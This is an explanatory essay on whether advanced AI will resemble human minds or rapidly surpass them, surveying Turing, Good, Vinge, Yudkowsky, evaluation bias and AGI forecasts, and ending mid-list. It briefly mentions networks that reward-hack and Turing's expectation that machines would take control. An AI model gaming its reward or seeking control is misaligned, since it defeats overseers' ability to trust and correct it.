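# Will Advanced AI Think Like Humans or Quickly Surpass Them? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Consequences for Safety Planning

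## The two views and the questions they run together

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the early 1950s about what will happen once machines can do mental work, such as proving a theorem, writing software or holding a conversation, as well as people can. Some expect machines to pass human ability quickly, and they think most people will be slow to notice because people picture a machine mind as a version of their own. Others expect the first advanced systems to resemble people, since those systems learn from what people have written, and to stay near human ability long enough for governments and developers to prepare. Safety planning depends on who is right, because planners can wait for evidence before acting only if they expect the step from a human-level machine to a far more capable one to take years rather than months.

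"Human level" is vague unless a writer says which humans, so here it means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Other writers have in mind a trained expert or the best person in the world. Superintelligence here means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. A system that only matches human experts across the board falls between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

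These choices change the answer to any question about speed. Suppose one forecaster measures from when a machine matches the median adult to when it outperforms an entire research field, while another measures from when it matches the best living expert to when it first clearly beats that expert. They could watch the same machines over the same years and still disagree about the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

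Human-like cognition differs from human level. It means producing behaviour through internal processes similar to those in human minds, whatever the quality of the result. A child thinks in a human way but performs below the median adult, while a pocket calculator multiplies better than any adult without thinking in a human way. Fluent conversation makes the difference easy to forget because it encourages anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, motives or ways of thinking to something that is not human. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human-like performance does not necessarily amount to a human-like mind.

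### How developers build current systems

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large amount of mostly human-written text through the network and adjust the numbers so that the fragment that actually came next receives a higher probability. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the fragment at position t and p is the probability the network gave it. This penalty rises from zero as p falls from 1, and it rises most steeply when p is near 0. Training rewards good predictions however the network arrives at them, so the human origin of the text does not by itself show that the processing is human-like.

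Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which gives it a persona, or character, to enact, such as a helpful assistant. Many models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody needs to have demonstrated that behaviour. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* credits this technique for both AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and the newer "reasoning" language models. Those models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and they can use more computing power on a hard problem by writing a longer chain. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools. It can run code or search the web, read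 the results and choose its next step, often over many rounds.

How much of a model's ability comes from human examples therefore varies between systems. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a lecture covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) that language models, having learned from human text and images, still lacked an infant's ability to generate new knowledge through experience. He wanted data that comes from experience and keeps changing. Reinforcement learning and agents supply some such data, and Genewein and colleagues mention training on a system's own interactions as a possible way around a shortage of good text.

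### The underestimation argument

The expectation that machines will overtake people soon after equalling them is as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, that engineers could build machines that imitate the behaviour of the human mind very closely. He thought that such machines would probably soon surpass human powers once they got going, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

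I. J. Good, another British mathematician, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His guess about the first ultraintelligent machine gets less attention. He believed that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, that a theory of the human brain would partly explain its behaviour, and that people would probably build it in their own image. He declined to guess only about the later machines, which other machines would design. Good and Turing both expected machines to start out human-like and then rapidly become less so, and neither saw any tension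 between these expectations.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, quoted Good at length and gave a forecast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that if people can create a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can construct a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He later said that the answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly," a line quoted in Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us*. His 1993 paper also described how he could be wrong. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which would have left the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude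 short of a brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off and no runaway would occur.

What these authors lacked was an account of why other people would fail to expect any of this. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky provided one in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which appeared in 2008. Yudkowsky (2006), the circulated draft, traces the failure to the way people predict other minds by consulting their own, and adds that the whole distance from "village idiot to Einstein" is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. With this addition the argument has five steps:

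1. People model other minds on their own.
2. So they read AI progress on a scale marked out by the differences between one human and another.
3. On a wider scale, which takes in animals and possible machines, the human range (the span from a weak human performer to the best one) is narrow.
4. Nothing holds progress at human level.
5. Therefore forecasts and plans allow too little time.

The conclusion depends on a rate, which the other four steps do not supply. If the human range covers W units on some scale of ability, and AI ability rises by v units a year, then machines take W/v years to cross it. A narrow range makes W small but does not determine v. A range of 5 units takes four months to cross at 15 units a year, and five years at 1 unit a year. Good's explosion would fill this gap in the argument, because v would rise as machines took over the design work, but that is a further, contested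 claim. Yudkowsky later treated it as a separate problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how large the returns are when a machine reinvests its cognitive ability in improving that ability.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it too soon, whereas the argument predicts that people will underestimate AI. His mistake does not refute that claim about most people, since Good was not typical. It does suggest that someone can recognize that AI could go far beyond human intelligence and still be wrong about when.

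### The human-likeness argument

The opposing case is easier to find in pieces than whole. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Early advanced systems learn from human output.
2. So they share human ways of thinking and human limits.
3. So they stay near human level for a while.
4. Therefore human intuition applies to them, and planners have usable time.

The author Robert Wright defends part of the second step. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, he argues that language models carry out the core functions of the human mind, although nobody understood the brain well enough to copy it. He acknowledges that not everyone in the field would agree. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), for example, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do. Wright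 does not find the likeness reassuring, as the title of his interview indicates.

Much of the dispute is about how learning from people affects a machine. Yudkowsky's draft describes an enormous space of possible minds in which humans fill one tiny circle and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He wrote that before anyone had trained a large network on a substantial share of the world's text. A defender of the human-likeness argument can accept this description and reply that pretraining selects for minds that reproduce what people say, and that such minds may lie close to the human circle. Whether they do depends on how many different internal processes can produce the same text, which researchers can investigate in actual models.

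Human-like thinking might also come from the task itself, independently of the training text. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on human expertise, which describes an expert as someone who has learned the smallest set of cues that reveals what to do. Machine learning also favours the few features that predict well, so Sotala expected AI systems to develop roughly human-like mental representations. If his reasoning is sound, it should hold for reinforcement learning as well as for pretraining. Yet he also concluded that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that scenarios in which AI systems become major actors within days or weeks remain plausible. The second step of the human-likeness argument claims both that AI will think like humans and that it will share their limits, but a reader can accept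 the first claim and reject the second, as Sotala did.

### Four separate questions

Both arguments slide between questions that have separate answers:

- Inner workings: by what processes does a system produce its behaviour?
- Capability profile: which tasks does it do well, and which badly?
- Human ceiling: does progress stop at the level of the best humans?
- Speed: if progress continues, how long does the step from human level to far beyond it take?

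People conflate the first two questions in both directions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two mirror-image misconceptions, that these models think like humans and that they understand nothing. People arrive at the first by inferring a human-like mind from broad competence, and at the second by inferring a lack of understanding from the mechanism, next-word prediction without a body. The paper argues that current models have real functional understanding in bounded domains, including reasoning over several steps, but lack the lasting learning from use and the stable internal state that human-like understanding would require. Such uneven abilities make it less clear what reaching human level would mean. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models already exceed people in many respects without being general enough to count as AGI, so the first system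 to match the median human on most tasks will far exceed people on many of them.

How far AI will advance is also a separate question from how fast. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count, but they leave open how quickly it will improve. Growth in computing power could speed up progress, while diminishing returns to research could slow it down. A skeptic about superintelligence can make the reverse mistake of treating limits on intelligence as evidence that AI won't quickly surpass humans. Weather forecasts get less accurate further into the future, however much computing power the forecaster has, and some authors take such limits as a reason to expect little from greater intelligence. Sotala accepts the limits but points out that they don't show that humans are close to them, or that a machine would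 take long to go from below human ability to above it.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a real example of human-level performance by unfamiliar means. It used nearly all its computing power to look ahead through possible moves, and judged the resulting positions by a fairly crude rule. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, describes the result as Kasparov-level chess by a different kind of cognition. The opposite case, a human brain running in software at high speed, is hypothetical. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without arriving at a single human insight.

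| Case | Inner workings | Capability profile | Stops at human level? | Speed past human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain running fast in software (hypothetical) | Human | Human, apart from pace | In quality of thought, yes; in work per day, no | As fast as the hardware allows |
| Deep Blue and its successors | Search, unlike human play | Chess only | No; later programs are much stronger | Years |
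| Learner with expert-like representations (Sotala) | Roughly human-like | Could include fields too hard for people | No | Open; days or weeks not excluded |
| Pure imitator of human text, by alien means (hypothetical) | Unlike human | Close to that of the writers it copies | Yes, while it only imitates | None |

The rows also show that we can have intuition that works without time to use it, or the reverse, though the human-likeness argument leads us to expect both. Someone guarding the fast human brain could understand its wishes by ordinary sympathy and still respond far too late. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, so that he has nearly two years to think while they deliberate for one minute. Chess players had the opposite problem. Computers had already beaten two leading grandmasters by 1989, so the best players had eight years of warning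 before Kasparov lost, but for much of that time their sense of how a machine must play led them to believe that it could not happen.

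## Misjudging machines by human standards

The chess players who did not believe a machine could win judged it by how people play. They showed anthropocentric bias, which means treating the human way of doing a task as the only real way and so missing competence that takes another form. Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a machine that may lack them, usually leads people to overestimate the machine instead. The underestimation argument starts from the claim that people model other minds on their own. That habit can lead to either mistake, so the claim alone does not show whether people expect too little or too much of AI.

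### Too much credit and too little

ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, picked out keywords in what users typed and turned their statements into questions. Some users felt that it understood them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* defines the ELIZA effect as the tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. People do this even without conversation. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, fear and escape. One evolutionary explanation is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator did our ancestors little harm, while overlooking a real predator could kill them.

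Language models are harder to judge than ELIZA because they may deserve some of the credit people give them. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whose view the same review discusses, observe that the impression of talking to an agent quickly disappears with ELIZA but not with a current model. The reviewers are unconvinced because models can lose accuracy over a long conversation, and even one that stayed consistent might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. Still, the difference rules out simple keyword matching, which could not keep up that impression through an hour of questions on varied subjects, though it does not show which human capacities the model has.

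Anthropocentric bias is harder to notice because it can pass for scientific caution. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe it roughly as holding a language model to human standards without a good reason for choosing them, and refusing to consider that real competence might differ from ours. Psychologists accept that people can score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or score badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models almost always look for weaknesses hidden by good scores and seldom for abilities hidden by bad ones. They suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid anthropomorphism.

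Technical training does not prevent these mistakes. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and increasingly used in work on language models. They trace these terms to five assumptions, including that a model must use natural language to reason and that it should be evaluated with benchmarks made for humans. Anthropomorphism can also lead researchers to underestimate what models can do. For example, a researcher who expects a model to think in words may never try a design that works better without them.

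### Using oneself as the model

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, explains why judging others by oneself works well between people. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so an adaptation that needs many genes at once cannot evolve unless nearly everyone carries them. If an adaptation needed ten genes, and each occurred independently in half the population, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would have the complete adaptation. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal within a species. Asking "what would I do?" helps someone predict another person because their brains share the same basic design.

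Nothing guarantees such a likeness between a person and an AI, but people use the method anyway, often without noticing. Yudkowsky's main evidence is a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they described a being in one place who did one thing at a time. Barrett and Keil gave another group the same stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a fictional superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. These subjects also anthropomorphised, though significantly less than the group that read about God.

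This experiment bears on the speed question more directly than most examples of anthropomorphism because the subjects gave God human limits, such as a single location and a single stream of attention, and not just human feelings. Anyone who pictures an AI with the same limits will underestimate how much work it can do in a day. However, the study used short stories, and its subjects made no forecasts.

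Yudkowsky thinks the word "intelligence" adds to the problem because it makes people think of the differences between individuals, which psychologists summarise with g, a statistical factor derived from correlations between people's scores on different tests. He compares these differences to millimetres of height among giants. People then overlook the general ability that all humans share and that took people to the Moon. They imagine a superintelligence as very good at chess or abstract mathematics, but not as unusually persuasive or brilliant at long-term strategy. They may also assume that a gun would beat any intelligence, forgetting that human intelligence invented the gun. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) warns that the same habit can lead people to expect advanced AI later than they should.

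The chapter's case for speed begins with a different limit on human experience. People learn, practise and build on their discoveries, but they have never redesigned their own brains, which are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. Someone who takes human learning as the model will therefore picture a machine that keeps learning while its underlying design stays fixed. An AI that could redesign itself would not have this limit. That is a good reason to distrust the picture, but it doesn't settle how long each redesign would take.

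Yudkowsky also blames anthropomorphism for the opposite error, overrating AI, and suggests that it contributed to the field's embarrassing record of broken promises. When people are told only that a program is "intelligent", they imagine themselves in its place and readily predict what it will do, with or without evidence. A researcher who thinks this way will announce human-level AI too early. On Yudkowsky's account, then, people tend to overrate current programs and underrate what later ones could become. These errors could partly cancel out in a forecast of when machines will reach human level, but not in an estimate of how long the step beyond human level will take, because only the underrating applies there.

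### Fair comparisons

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that AI researchers should learn from animal psychologists, who have spent a century on similar problems. Animal psychologists worked hard to avoid false positives, in which an observer reads human-like thought into an animal. Only recently have they confronted false negatives, in which an observer misses an ability because the animal does not show it in the human way. Buckner adds that observers often judge nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation".

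He applies this to four common criticisms of deep neural networks, which have many layers of simple processing units. Critics say that these networks need too much data, that small changes to an image can fool them, and that nobody can see why they reach their decisions. They also say that networks trained by reward "reward-hack", finding tricks that earn the reward without solving the problem. Buckner answers each criticism by examining people as closely as the critics examine machines. He argues that human decisions are opaque too and that humans are notorious reward-hackers. He adds that a network's strange classification of an altered image may even be correct.

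Buckner has the most to explain in his reply on data. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on more than 160,000 recorded games by human masters, and the program then played over 100 million games against versions of itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated, cannot have played more than 50,000 games in his life. Buckner responds that human learning involves more training examples than people usually assume. For Go, those extra examples would have to make up for a two-thousandfold difference in games played. His demand that researchers count the human's examples as carefully as the machine's is still reasonable.

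Buckner deliberately keeps his defence narrow. He leaves language aside, and he leaves open whether networks can combine concepts in new ways on the fly, carry their skills over to very different tasks, or distinguish causes from correlations. A system that could replace a scientist would need all of these abilities, so someone could accept every one of his rebuttals and still think such a system was far off.

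Millière and Rathkopf extend the analysis to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. They call the assumption that a model's failure always reveals a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, a feature of the test or the system that is unrelated to the ability under study.

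In "the keys that the man by the cabinets wants are rusty", a reader has to connect "are" with "keys" across a clause that contains other nouns. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on much harder sentences of this kind, with clauses nested inside one another, and the people did better. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on, which showed that the original comparison had measured preparation as well as grammar.

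The amount of computation a model may use before it answers can have a similar effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that repeatedly refines its internal state without writing anything down. The researchers gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few rounds of internal processing, the model preferred "jars". With more rounds, it switched to the right answer, "glow sticks". A tester who stopped it early would have concluded that it lacked the common sense to solve the problem. The model also reasoned without words, contrary to the assumption that Ibrahim and Cheng question.

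Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for a different mistake, which is refusing to count a model's success because its method is not the human one. They agree that a giant table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition, since it could not handle a new sum. But a network that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no human adds that way. On this view, competence should be judged by how general the method is rather than by how closely it resembles a human's.

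A dispute about analogies shows how hard these ideas can be to apply. Webb and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" and found that the models could match or surpass average human performance. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and performance fell, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program that runs code. Millière and Rathkopf agree that counting could explain the gap. But if researchers could treat any missing skill as separate from the ability under test, no failure would ever count against a model. Whether counting is separate is debatable here, because the new alphabet was meant to test whether a model could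 apply the idea of "the next letter" to an unfamiliar sequence.

The answer to this dispute matters less for safety planning than for psychology. If a model solves the puzzles once it can run code, a developer who supplies that tool has a system that solves them. Planners need to know what the whole system can do with good preparation, enough computation and suitable tools. Tests that leave these out will underestimate its abilities.

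Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection, open to a defender of the human-likeness argument, that human thinking may be the proper standard for language models because they learn from human data. They reply that researchers can, and presumably must, start with human abilities as a guide to what to look for, but that this does not make resemblance to humans a condition for having an ability.

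### Machines on human tests

Melanie Mitchell, who carried out the alphabet experiment with Lewis, worries more about overestimates. In her newsletter essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she discusses giving AI systems IQ tests, school admission tests and medical licensing exams. Even when such a test works well for people, it may rely on assumptions that fail for a machine, which can memorise material, retrieve something close to the answer, or exploit a shortcut. A person who passes a medical exam can usually also take a patient's history and notice when a story does not add up. The exam does not check these skills because people with the medical knowledge it checks tend to have them too, but a machine may not, so somebody has to test it for them separately.

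Describing machine abilities in human terms can exaggerate progress in the same way. When a developer reports that a model "understands" a contract, readers will expect it to have all the abilities of a lawyer who understands one, although the evidence may be a score on a set of questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* extends this criticism to experts, because their choice of words can assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute.

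Quanta Magazine's interview with Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues. Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and wants to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. She and Yudkowsky therefore agree that AI does not work like a human mind, but they draw different conclusions. Yudkowsky concludes that machines may go much further than people imagine, while Mitchell is concerned that people may overestimate what a good score on a human test shows.

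They can both be right if AI ability does not lie on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the idea that AI progress runs along one line from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman capacities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. People who apply a human pattern to such a system will both infer from its strengths that it has other abilities it lacks and infer from its blunders that its strengths are not real.

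### The human brain in forecasting

Some forecasters use the human brain as a measure of computing power, without assuming that machines will think as people do. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. An anchor here is a biological quantity from which a forecaster estimates how much computation it will take to create AGI. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique that he wrote as an invented dialogue, summarises the method in roughly these steps:

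1. Estimate how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, a neural network would need to match a human brain.
2. Estimate how many examples it would take to train a network of that size.
3. Combine these to get the total computation for training.
4. Project when that much computation will become affordable, given improvements in hardware and algorithms.

If a network has P parameters and needs D examples, training it takes about C = k × P × D operations, where k is the number of operations per parameter and example. Yudkowsky puts the scale at ten trillion rounds of training on a network with 300 trillion parameters. The method also assumes that better algorithms will halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The forecast date is the year when this falling requirement meets the rising supply of computation. Cotra's median was 2050, with a wide range on both sides.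 She also considered other anchors, including the computation in one human lifetime, which gives much earlier dates, and in the whole of evolution, which gives later ones.

This approach is attractive because even a large mistake about the brain changes the predicted date fairly little. If the computation that developers can afford doubles every T years, an error of a factor of f in C shifts the date by T × log₂ f years. With a doubling every year, a thousandfold error shifts it by only about ten years. This holds as long as computation is what limits developers.

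Yudkowsky denies that the brain's computing power can be used to predict when AGI will arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he thinks they use computation just as differently. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel, while a chip can perform a billion steps in sequence each second. How much computation AGI requires depends on how much its designers know, and Yudkowsky sees no way to plot that knowledge on a graph.

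Yudkowsky offers the roboticist Hans Moravec as a warning. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that level by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Several readers objected that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. They said Moravec had predicted only the hardware for 2010, and one argued that he expected machines with human-level intelligence by 2028. The example shows that powerful enough hardware does not by itself produce human-level AI, but it may not count as a failed forecast.

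In a comment on the critique, Carl Shulman defended forecasts that rely mainly on computation. He wrote that the computing power available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few, so computation was the biggest source of change. Paul Christiano gave figures from chess. With modern algorithms, a programmer could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. With modern hardware, the same victory would have cost far less than a thousandth as much. By that measure, hardware mattered more than algorithms. But Christiano added that no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old algorithms up to the standard of 2015, so algorithms mattered more for reaching that level. Extra computation seems to help a given method only up to a point, after which further progress requires a better one.

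Yudkowsky believes that brain-based estimates overstate the computation AGI needs, since engineers will find more efficient methods than evolution did. If so, forecasts based on those estimates should predict AGI too late. In his dialogue, however, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out that the same reasoning would have led someone in 1988 to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky rightly gives this objection some weight. Engineers may need less computation than a brain uses, but they may also take decades to learn how to use the computation they have.

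### Whether forecasts have erred low

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list unpredictability among the factors that worsen AI risks, because capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Changes in long-range forecasts fit that claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimates had moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. (Language models drafted most of the review under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

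In the largest surveys, AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, the median moved from 2164 to 2116. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. By early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s.

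When a researcher changes her forecast from 2060 to 2047, the first forecast may still turn out to be right, since neither year has arrived. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts, against which to check forecasters' accuracy, as one of the field's main weaknesses. Still, a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters had been giving too little weight to something. If they were making full use of what they knew, new evidence would move their forecasts earlier about as often as later. This evidence is weakened because the forecasting methods aren't fully independent. People who answer surveys and people who trade in prediction markets read the same news.

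The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey, the two medians were 69 years apart, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could in principle do all their work. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the change between 2022 and 2023.

Some forecasts about AGI have already passed their dates, and the ones Yudkowsky's dialogue recalls erred in the other direction, by being too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a self-improving AI would leave humans behind, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Vinge's 1993 paper opened by claiming that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, although it later gave a range that runs to 2030. Like Good, both men took superintelligence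 seriously and still set a date too early.

Yudkowsky expected superintelligence too soon, but he also expected too little of backpropagation, the technique behind much of the progress that followed. It works out how to adjust each number in a neural network to reduce the network's errors, and developers now use it to train large language models. In his 2006 draft he compared the early faith in layered networks trained this way to alchemy. He could fairly answer that the early believers had no good grounds for their confidence. In 2021 he also suggested that AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had surprised him by how far general methods could go without much adjustment for each field.

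The survey figures cannot show whether so many researchers have had to move their dates earlier because people compare machines with themselves, since several other causes would produce the same pattern. People may have a poor intuition for exponential growth and expect next year's improvement to be about as large as last year's. Investment may also have grown faster than anyone had reason to expect. Disagreement among experts is another problem for the psychological explanation. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A bias that all humans share could make everyone's estimate too late, but it cannot explain why one colleague says 2030 and another says 2060.

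These explanations make different predictions, which a forecasting tournament could test. Its organisers could ask some questions that compare AI with people, such as when an AI will diagnose patients as well as an experienced doctor, and others that do not, such as how much computation the largest training run will use in three years. If forecasters go wrong because they picture machines as versions of themselves, they should do noticeably worse on the first kind of question. If they misjudge exponential growth, they should underestimate the pace of change on both kinds.

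## How wide the human range of ability is

The underestimation argument depends on the human range being narrow. If it is, a machine that matches a weak human performer will soon match the best one. The opening post of *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion, links the width of the range to safety because it determines how long people have between AI that can change the economy and AI that could threaten human survival.

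### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known version of the claim comes from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), which describes two diagrams from his lectures. The first shows the range of intelligence people meet in everyday life, on a line from "village idiot" to Einstein. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. Yudkowsky writes that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much difference either. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be way off on the right.

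Yudkowsky argues that the human range of ability is narrow, mainly because human brains are so alike. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them would be like small adjustments to the same engine. In his 2008 chapter, he also argues from genetics that complex mental machinery has to be nearly universal within a species. Evolution has also had little time to make people differ. Our species is roughly a hundred thousand years old, while the evolution of early mammals into humans took something like a hundred million years.

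Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrated the claim with dates. A forecaster who spaces the steps evenly might expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If the second diagram is right, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander found this convincing until he saw historical data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies past and likely future AI progress. In many fields, computers had taken decades to go from mediocre to outstanding human performance.

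### Similar brains, different performance

A list of shared brain parts is weak evidence for a narrow range, since a mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) argues that even a shared design would not show that a machine able to match the weakest humans will soon match the best. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which reach hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude that once it reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them. But a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank. It already has the design of a fast car, which the home-made car lacks, so an afternoon's repair would make it fast.

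Similarly, the smartest people may have better-working copies of a design that everyone shares. The brain of a person with a severe cognitive impairment contains nearly all the design work behind a genius's brain, while an AI that performs equally badly may contain almost none of it. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI began outperforming dead people long ago and did not then quickly surpass living ones.

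She also explains why people would differ in ability no matter how hard it is to improve a brain. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them. In the simplest case, a harmful variant that arises at rate u per generation and cuts its carriers' offspring by a fraction s settles at a frequency of about u/s. Neither u nor s depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so an engineer can learn little about that difficulty from the spread of human ability. The spread is therefore weaker evidence about whether AI will cross the human range quickly or slowly, and even a wide spread does not prove that the crossing will be slow.

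Human performance varies a lot. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Some of these differences surely come from training and motivation, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so they are poor measures of underlying intelligence.

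Alexander accepted that mutations could produce variation but still could not see why the gap between a mouse and an average person would fail to dwarf the gap between that person and Einstein. He considered three other explanations:

- **The brain suits some tasks badly.** A brain solves hard equations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares chess beginners to a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only the game Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Masters may simply be able to use more of the machine. Driving does not fit this explanation, because it uses the skills of seeing and moving that brains evolved for, and self-driving cars in 2017 still seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.
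- **Machines have mixed abilities.** A machine may be far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others, so that its overall result falls in the human range. Alexander found it odd that the average should land there so often. A reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance.
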